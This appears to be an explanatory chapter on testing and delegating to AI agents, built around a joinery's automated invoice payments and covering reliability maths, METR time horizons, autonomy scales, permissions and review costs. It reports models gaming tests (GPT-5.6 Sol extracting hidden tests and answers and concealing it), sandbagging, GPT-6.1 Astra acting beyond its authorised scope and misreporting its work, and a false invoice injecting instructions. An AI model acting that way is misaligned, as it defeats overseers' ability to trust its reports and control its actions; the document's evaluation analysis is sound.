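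A claim in this form also makes it easier to see when a score no longer applies. A firm that connects Astra to its own software uses the model named in the table, but possibly with a different harness, more tools and a much smaller budget. The firm would have to test that combination before relying on it.

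## Testing whether a system can carry a task through

A right answer shows only that a system knew what to do at one point. When the joinery's model names the correct three invoices, the owner still doesn't know whether it would notice a rejected payment or stop after the third payment. To complete the task, the system has to get every step right or fix the ones it gets wrong.

### Reliability over many steps

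In the simplest model, a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then p^n. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Steps in the task | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
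| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

The joinery's weekly run has only five tool calls, so if each call is correct 99% of the time, the run finishes without a mistake 95% of the time. A year of weekly runs has 260 calls, and the chance of a year without a mistake is about 7%.

Mistakes are often not independent. An average of 99% per step could also come from a system that does 99 jobs in 100 perfectly and gets every step of the remaining job wrong. That system would complete 99% of its jobs, while multiplying the per-step rate over 100 steps would predict 37%. Because such predictions can be badly wrong, evaluators have to run whole tasks to measure how often a system completes them.

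### What error recovery changes

The simple model also assumes that the system never notices a mistake. Suppose it catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm. The chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing the task becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n. For 100 steps at 99% each:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing the task |
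|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A system that repairs 90% of its mistakes is therefore as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many. But some steps can't be undone. If three of the 100 steps are irreversible payments, and the system repairs 90% of its mistakes on the other 97, the chance of completing the task is 0.999^97 × 0.99^3, or about 88%. Checking can also introduce mistakes. If the system repairs 90% of its mistakes on every step but spoils one correct step in 200 while checking, the chance drops to about 55%.

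Testers can measure recovery by causing problems on purpose. At the joinery, they could make the bank's website time out just after the second payment. A good system would check whether the payment had gone through before sending it again. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a similar test in which testers change the layout of websites and the format of data, then record how often the system still succeeds. A system that passes only when nothing goes wrong will have a much lower success rate at work than in the test.

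### Realistic or artificial tasks

An artificial task, such as a game in ARC-AGI-3, is easy to score and to repeat under the same conditions, but success on it may not carry over to messier work. Morris and colleagues prefer realistic tasks for this reason. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, because no fixed list could cover everything a general system might do.

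The joinery could test the system on last year's invoices, since it already knows which ones it should have paid. It would first have to remove the answers from the ledger and replace the real payment service with a copy that moves no money. If the system passes the test but then fails when a supplier sends a photograph of a crumpled invoice, that suggests the test tasks are too artificial.

### Full or partial credit

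Chojecki separates a quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, from strict success, which requires the quality score to reach a threshold set in advance. The same system's results can differ greatly between the two measures.

| System | What it does | Score with partial credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes nine checkpoints in every task | 90% | 0% |
| B | Completes seven tasks and fails the other three at the start | 70% | 70% |

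System A looks better with partial credit, but someone has to finish every one of its jobs. That may be acceptable if the missing checkpoint is a polite closing line in an email, but not if it is the payment. Partial credit is most useful to developers, who need to know where a system fails and whether a new version gets further. An owner who wants to run the system unattended needs to know the share of tasks it completes.

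The scoring rule affects how to read Astra's 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, a figure that AGI Society attributes to OpenAI. If the figure counts only complete tasks, Astra finished 72.6% of them. If it is an average that includes partial credit, the share Astra finished could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. A claim about OSWorld 2.0 should therefore state the scoring rule next to the percentage, and preferably give both the completion rate and the partial-credit average.

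### METR's time horizon

A test also needs a required success rate, and the choice of rate can change the result by a factor of four or more. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures the length of task that a system can complete. Length means the time a skilled person would need. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

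METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For two times, this is the square root of their product, so 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours.) For other tasks it relies on estimates. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. A common form of such a curve is:

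p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- p(t) is the predicted success rate.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is assumed to be exactly 16 hours, b equals 1, and the formula then gives the other two rows of this table.

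| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The same model can therefore have a horizon of two working days or ten minutes. The 50% figure is useful when someone will check the result and a failure only means trying again, but it is a poor guide for payments that nobody checks.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. High reliability is hard to establish because it takes many runs. A tester who sees no failures needs five runs to be 95% confident that a system succeeds more than 50% of the time, 14 runs for more than 80%, and 299 for more than 99%. A joinery that runs its payments once a week would need almost six years without a failure to reach 299 runs, so it would have to test the system on old invoices.

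A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a system always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This supports the doubt that mistakes are independent, since many failures came from particular tasks rather than from bad luck. It also helps an owner with a repetitive job, who can find out whether the system always succeeds at it.

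METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, with clearer instructions and results that a program can score. The people who set the reference times were new to each task, so they were more like freelancers on their first day than employees who know the firm. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

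In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder, only five took 16 hours or more, which is why METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the same account, that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures can't be properly compared with the table above without the success rate.

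### How to score cheating

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

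METR could treat these attempts as failures, discard them or count them as successes. To see the difference, suppose a system makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three successes by cheating and three failures. The middle columns below give its success rate and the 50% horizon from the formula with b = 1. The last two columns give METR's estimates for Sol.

| Cheating attempts | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
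|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 57% | 21 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 37 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first treatment, METR's usual rule, puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The last would put Sol far ahead of both, with a horizon of almost seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had supplied.

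Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes measures the ability to find loopholes. Counting them as failures is the best rule for someone who wants the task done, though it may underestimate a system that could have solved the task honestly. Where possible, the tester should close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a report should include the instructions and the number of cheating attempts.

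Evaluators can report how often a system cheats only if they check for it. Lassiter and Bent's survey cites research finding that agents often exploit shortcuts and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise them. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs in its records, and several people then review them. Anyone judging a system should be wary of a high score if the test's report doesn't mention such a check. Cheating also raises the question of whether a system stays within its authorised scope, which affects what its owner can delegate to it.

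### Results from paid work

Some AI companies now record how agents perform on real tasks from their own staff, which come with unclear instructions, old code and colleagues waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

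The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
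| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The two kinds of work at the top consist mostly of watching and answering, which an adviser could do. The other three require the agent to build or start something. This fits the idea that a system can be much better at advising than at acting, although the tasks may also differ in length and difficulty.

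OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. This can distort a trend in either direction. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. With 50 of each, it completes 50 out of 100. If staff start to trust it and give it 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, it completes only 32, even though the agent is the same. A company could separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks by giving every new model the same set of old tasks.

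Naam, a critic of forecasts of very fast progress, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

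A rough check supports the size of his OpenAI figure. If the two groups of tasks in October had typical lengths of three and six hours, a METR-style curve through their success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. These estimates are uncertain because the curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizon is extrapolated well beyond them.

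The gap does not prove that METR measured its tasks badly. Someone who already knows a piece of software may need far less time than METR's newcomers, and Naam says others had estimated the difference at up to tenfold. His benchmark figures are extrapolations from general capability scores, and Google has published data for only one period. Still, a company deciding whether to let agents do its own work unsupervised should give more weight to OpenAI's 35% than to a time horizon based on self-contained tasks.

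### Counting human help

A test can forbid human help, allow and count it, or allow it without counting it. The last option makes a system look more independent than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI published measurements from the previous six months, which it called preliminary. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

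Fortune (2026) describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, which would mean they would take a person much longer. But eWeek and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* both refer to human working time, as do OpenAI's November figures, so four to eight hours is more likely the time a person would need.

The finding concerns only successful tasks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed on 60, and need help with 33 of those. Their success rate is 60% with help, but it would be only 27% if they worked unattended, assuming those 33 tasks would have failed without help.

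The amount of human help an agent needs matters too. On a six-hour job, an agent that needs ten minutes of a person's time saves almost all of the work, while one that needs four hours of corrections saves two hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Testers should therefore record how long people spend on instructions, interventions and checks, including finding mistakes after the agent has finished.

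People's impressions are a poor substitute for such records. METR reviewed data at Anthropic from August to October. In informal polls, staff there said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

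### Work without a checkable answer

In most of these tests, someone can check whether the task is complete. Much professional work cannot be checked this way, and the person doing it has to judge what is worth doing and whether the result is good. METR's November update includes tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

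One likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, which may take months to judge. OpenAI's staff believe they are still better than AI at choosing promising ideas, though one specialist doubted that this would last.

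How far these failures count against a claim of AGI depends on the standard. Morris and colleagues say that a system falls short of a given level if it can't do tasks that people typically can. Most people can't design a useful test for AI systems, so a system's failure to do so is better evidence against Expert AGI than against Competent AGI, unless the comparison is with people trained in that work. For an employer, the result is a reason to keep a person in charge of deciding what to work on.

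### Knowing when to ask for help

Counting every intervention against a system would penalize it for asking for help, which is sometimes the right action. If the timber merchant insists on two deliveries and the ledger shows one, the joinery's model cannot find out what arrived in the yard and should ask the owner. Morris and colleagues want tests for AGI to measure whether a system can recognize when to ask for help. They also regard this ability as a condition for full autonomy, since an agent that works without constant oversight will still sometimes need to consult someone.

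Chojecki's measure of autonomy leaves this out. It counts the actions a system takes without interruption, up to a limit. With a limit of 20, an agent that stops after six actions to ask about the duplicate would score 0.3 on that task, and an agent that takes 20 actions and pays the merchant twice would score 1. Chojecki scores quality separately, but someone who looked only at the autonomy score would wrongly choose the agent that paid twice.

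A better method is to include cases where the system should ask and cases where it should not. Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that does this for tool calls. It counts a response as correct if the model makes the right call when one is needed, or makes no call when none is needed. The joinery could treat "ask the owner" as one more tool and score it the same way. For example, it could test three systems on 100 sets of invoices, 20 of which contain a question that only the owner can answer.

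| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary questions asked, out of 20 | 18 | 5 | 20 |
| Unnecessary questions asked | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Recall: share of necessary questions that it asked | 90% | 25% | 100% |
| Precision: share of its questions that were necessary | 69% | 100% | 20% |
| Cases where it guessed instead of asking | 2 | 15 | 0 |

System B interrupts the owner least, so it would look the most independent in a count of interventions, but it guesses 15 times. System C never guesses, but it saves her very little work. System A is probably the best choice, unless two wrong guesses would do too much damage.

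To ask at the right time, a system needs what Morris and colleagues call calibration, the ability to judge beforehand how well it will do and afterwards how well it did. Testers can measure this by having the system estimate its chance of success before each task. If it estimates 90% for each of 50 tasks but completes only 30, its real success rate is 60%, and it will often carry on when it should ask. Testers should also ask it after each task, before it sees its score, how well it did. They need to check that answer against the record, because METR found that Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

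The test should also include the person using the system. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A system can ask the right question at the right moment and still fail if the user mistakes it for a routine notice and clicks "approve".

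## Deciding how much to delegate to a system

Suppose the joinery's system has worked through a year of old invoices without a mistake and consulted the owner whenever it should have. She now knows that it can pay her suppliers alone, but she still has to decide whether to let it. Morris and colleagues keep "No AI" as an option even for a future with AGI, because a system's ability to act autonomously does not settle whether it should. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, learners would need to practise, examiners would need to watch candidates drive, and sensors could fail in extreme weather. An apprentice at the joinery might likewise do the invoices by hand to learn the work.

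The owner can choose a different level of autonomy for each task. In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI. But they also expected general systems to be better at some tasks than others, which could justify more autonomy on the tasks a system does best. The joinery's system could pay routine electricity bills on its own but only advise on whether to change timber merchant.

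### Two scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy by the role of the AI, on a scale from 0 to 5. Feng and colleagues describe it by the role of the user, on a scale from 1 to 5, and list the controls the user must have at each level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the user | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a person does everything | Not on the scale | |
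| 1 | Tool: automates minor parts of a task that a person fully controls | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The plan itself, and a say before any action |
| 2 | Consultant: does a substantial part, but only when a person asks | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | The ability to take over and hand back, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal partner | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback |
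| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person guides it or does parts of the task | Approver: steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions she can adjust |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: watches the activity log | An emergency off switch |

Both scales use the words "consultant" and "collaborator", but one applies them to the AI and the other to the user. An AI consultant has little autonomy because it waits until someone calls on it, while an agent whose user is the consultant has a good deal more because it leads the work and calls on the user. The phrase "consultant level" in a policy or contract is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

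The difference between a user who consults and one who approves is also easy to miss. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writing a research report asks a user acting as a consultant what she wants from the report. If the user is an approver, the agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. Similarly, if the joinery were short of money, a system could ask the owner which suppliers matter most, or it could propose paying the timber merchant first and ask her to approve. The owner has more influence in the first case, although she answers one question either way.

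The invoice system can sit almost anywhere on the two scales, depending on how the owner sets it up.

| Set-up at the joinery | Role of the AI | Role of the owner |
|---|---|---|
| It says which invoices to pay when she asks | Consultant (2) | Operator (1) |
| It checks the ledger while she rings the merchant | Collaborator (3) | Collaborator (2) |
| It plans the payments and asks for her priorities | Expert (4) | Consultant (3) |
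| It prepares each payment and waits for a click | Expert (4) | Approver (4) |
| It pays alone but asks about the duplicate | Agent (5) | Approver (4) |
| It pays alone, and she can only switch it off | Agent (5) at most | Observer (5) |

The last two rows show the main disagreement. Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous system to consult people at times. For Feng and colleagues, a fully autonomous system gives the user no way to take part, and when it meets an obstacle it keeps trying or finds a way around it. The system that asks about the duplicate is therefore fully autonomous on Morris and colleagues' scale but not on Feng and colleagues'.

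A level also applies to a particular task. If a system runs every night and lists the invoices to pay, the owner is an observer of the list-making but a collaborator in paying the suppliers, because she makes the payments herself.

The user's role is the more practical scale for choosing permissions, because each level comes with controls that developers can build and test. Feng and colleagues think an operator's level of control suits people learning a skill and high-stakes work that takes expertise. The approver's role suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions, but it creates a security risk because the agent may have to store passwords.

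### Autonomy certificates

A firm that buys an agent can't easily tell how the agent will behave. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would write an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and submit it with a working copy of the agent. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. If the joinery's agent were certified to read the ledger and then gained a payment tool, the developer would have to apply again.

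The testers would look for the least help the agent needs to reach a required success rate. They would first run it alone, then with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Suppose the required rate is 95%, and the agent handles 88 out of 100 sets of invoices alone, 92 with approvals, and 97 when it can also consult the owner. It would count as a level 3 agent.

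This procedure fits awkwardly with the view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent that reads invoices badly would fail the first round, and so would an agent designed to stop for approval. Evaluators could distinguish the two only by checking the log of what the user did. A lower level of autonomy is also not necessarily much safer. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn its own revenue after one click of approval poses similar risks to one that needs no click.

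### What delegation involves

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a task from splitting it up and handing out the parts. A person who delegates also transfers authority and responsibility, sets boundaries, makes her intention clear and establishes some basis for trust. The instruction "Pay this week's suppliers" only assigns a task. To delegate it, the joinery's owner might add that the system may use the current account, pay up to £4,500 in total and £3,500 in any one payment, and send money only to account numbers already in the ledger. She might also require it to report each payment the same day, and end its permission on Friday evening.

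Such limits are necessary because of what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when a person gives a task to someone whose motives differ from hers. A bookkeeper might pay a friend's firm first, for example, or hide a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues think most present AI systems arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified goal can have a similar effect. If the owner tells the system only to avoid overdue invoices, it can succeed by paying everything at once, including the duplicate. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or could detect that they were being tested. A clean test record therefore doesn't rule out a hidden agenda.

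An employer can manage a bookkeeper with a bonus or the threat of dismissal. For markets where agents work for many clients, Tomašev and colleagues suggest substitutes such as a public record of past work and a deposit that an agent forfeits if it fails. A good record could earn an agent higher spending limits and less supervision. But an agent could build an excellent record by accepting only easy jobs, so a client should check that the record covers jobs like the one she is delegating.

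#### Limits and monitoring

A permission can specify what a system may do with a tool as well as which tools it may use. The joinery could let the system read the suppliers' rows in the ledger but not the payroll. Tomašev and colleagues would give standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they want permissions that cover a single task and expire when it ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

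One reason for such tight limits is the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a system into misusing its legitimate permissions. A false invoice could contain text that tells the model to send the money elsewhere. The bank would see an ordinary payment from an authorised user. A rule that allows payments only to known account numbers would stop this one even if the trick worked.

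The owner can monitor results, for example by reading the bank statement in the evening, or she can monitor the process by following each tool call as it happens. Following the process takes more effort, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for long or critical tasks. They warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what goes on inside it. The harness's log of payments is therefore better evidence than the model's account of them.

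#### Revoking authority and passing work on

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a permission for a set period. The owner can revoke the permission early if the agent misbehaves. Automatic expiry is a sensible default for a small firm because the permission ends even if everyone forgets about it. Tomašev and colleagues add automatic cut-offs that cancel an agent's permissions as soon as monitoring detects something suspicious. The next step depends on whether the damage can be undone. Another agent can rewrite a bad email draft, but after a failure in critical, irreversible work the system should stop at once or call a person.

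An agent may also delegate. Suppose the joinery's system passes the query about the duplicate to a second agent that writes to suppliers. That agent needs the order number and permission to send one email, but no access to the bank. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the first agent be able to pass on only the authority that the smaller task requires. The owner can't watch every agent in a long chain, so each agent would check the work of the agent it delegated to and send a signed report back up the chain.

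Long chains are also risky because agents tend to carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass far down the chain. If each hand-off preserves the owner's intention 95% of the time, four hand-offs preserve it only about 81% of the time. As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose a fixed point at which an agent must stop and ask the person at the top of the chain for new authority.

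These precautions take time and money, sometimes more than a short, safe and predictable task is worth. The owner then needs a way to decide which actions deserve her attention.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a review saves on average with what it costs. The owner should review an invoice when:

e × c × L > r

- e is the chance that the system gets the invoice wrong.
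- c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.
- L is the loss if an error goes through.
- r is the cost of one review.

Suppose the system gets 1% of invoices wrong, the owner's review catches half of the errors, and each review costs £2 of her time. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, a review saves an average of 0.5% of the invoice (0.01 × 0.5).

| Invoice | Average saving from a review | Worth £2? |
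|---|---|---|
| £50 | £0.25 | No |
| £450 | £2.25 | Just |
| £610 | £3.05 | Yes |
| £2,000 | £10 | Yes |
| £3,200 | £16 | Yes |

The break-even point is £2 / 0.005, or £400. The owner should therefore check all three payments in the original example, though the £450 for hinges and screws is only £50 above that point.

#### Irreversible actions

L is the money that the firm can't get back, which may differ from the amount on the invoice. If a familiar supplier returns 90% of mistaken payments, the loss on a £2,000 invoice is £200 on average. A review then saves £1, so it isn't worth paying £2 for. If the money goes to a fraudster and can't be recovered, the review saves the full £10. The loss can also be larger than the payment. If a mistake over a £50 order of hinges would cost the joinery a £5,000 job, a review is worth £25.

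The owner can sometimes reduce the loss from a mistake instead of adding a review. If the bank holds each payment for a day and lets her cancel it, she can undo most mistakes and needs to approve fewer payments in advance.

Relying on averages is also risky for two reasons. First, some invoices are more likely to be false than others. If one in ten invoices with a new account number is false, reviewing even a £50 one saves £2.50 on average. Second, one large loss could ruin a firm with £6,000 in the bank, even if the average result is good, so the firm should check any payment that could empty its account.

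#### Careless approval

The rule also assumes that the reviewer pays attention. Suppose the joinery grows and receives 200 invoices a week, 20 of them for £2,000 and 180 for £50. The table compares three ways of reviewing them. It assumes that someone who hurries through them all spends £0.50 worth of time on each but catches only 10% of the errors.

| What the owner reviews | Errors caught | Cost of reviews | Losses avoided | Net result |
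|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the £2,000 invoices, carefully | 50% | £40 | £200 | £160 gain |
| Everything, carefully | 50% | £400 | £245 | £155 loss |
| Everything, in a hurry | 10% | £100 | £49 | £51 loss |

The hurried reviewer does worst on the large invoices, which matter most. She avoids only £40 of losses on them, compared with £200 for someone who checks nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues describe the cause as alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests, most of them unimportant, start to approve by habit. They recommend letting low-risk actions through without interruption and making approval harder when risk or uncertainty is high, for instance by asking the reviewer to give a reason. Feng and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an agent with its own goals could exploit a bored user to get risky actions approved.

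Careless approval is hard to notice because the records show a click beside every payment, whether or not the owner checked it. She can measure it by planting false invoices among the real ones and blocking payment on them. If she catches only two out of 20, c is about 10% and the break-even point rises from £400 to £2,000. She should then have the system ask for her approval less often.

### How people delegate in practice

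Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what users of one company's models actually do. The study used records of whole sessions, including a sample of 500,000, from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. These calls come from a wider range of uses, but the researchers could look at each one only in isolation.

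Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

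That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented harm. As the researchers acknowledge, experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. Watching also works better for programming than for payments, because a programmer can usually test and undo a bad change, while an owner who interrupts after £3,200 has left the account is too late to stop the payment.

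Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. This supports the view that autonomy depends on more than capability, since users' habits and ambitions and the product's design also seem to matter. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, though it sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion.

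Among the customers' tool calls, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals but only 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Some of the riskiest calls seemed to be part of security tests. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, so the low rate of irreversible actions may not apply in other fields. In the joinery's weekly run, for example, three of the five calls move money.

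Based on the study, Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one approval a minute, that would be 1,200 approvals a week, and few people would read the last hundred requests as carefully as the first. But this does not rule out requiring approval for irreversible actions, which the study found to be rare.

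### When a system should ask first

Developers can also train a model to stop and ask, regardless of which approvals the user has set up. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, and to get approval or confirmation before acting 11% of the time. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

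OpenAI has put more weight on permission. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke of a standard for "staying within scope and authorisation" and for how a model reports its work to the user. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rule based on consequences, requiring an agent to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. Their rule is a research proposal, not a policy for Google's products.

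The three reasons for asking can lead to different behaviour. The table shows what a system would do if it followed only one of them.

| Situation at the joinery | Asks when unsure | Asks when it lacks permission | Asks before irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't tell whether a refundable £50 bill is due this week or next | Asks | Pays | Pays |
| It is sure that moving £500 from savings, which it could move back, would prevent a shortage, but it has permission only for the current account | Moves the money | Asks | Moves the money |
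| It is sure that a £3,200 payment is correct and within its limits, but the bank can't recall it | Pays | Pays | Asks |

A system that asks for help only when it is unsure relies on the model's calibration, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident. The harness can check whether an action is permitted and reversible without relying on the model's confidence. Tests of whether a system asks for help should include cases where it is unsure, where it lacks permission, and where the action can't be undone.

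### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI made scope a condition of release in September 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it could also carry on without asking for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. In some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*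 adds that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, which the reports do not name.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A test that counts only finished tasks can hide this trade-off. Suppose an old model finishes 80 out of 100 jobs, all within scope, and stops on the other 20. A new model finishes 92, but 15 of them by doing something nobody authorised. The new model scores 12 jobs higher, although it finished only 77 within scope.

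These two faults also weaken the usual safeguards. If the model doesn't ask when it should, an approval step that relies on it to request approval will fail, so the harness or the bank has to hold the payment whatever the model does. If the model's reports are inaccurate, a reviewer who relies on them will catch fewer errors, so c falls just when e has risen.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the press accounts, which rely heavily on a single Wall Street Journal report, don't say how often the model went beyond its scope. But OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of the results, which suggests it took them seriously. This is a clear example of a developer deciding to delegate less to a more capable system. OpenAI intends to investigate what caused the problem and keep improving the underlying model.

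### The dispute over full autonomy

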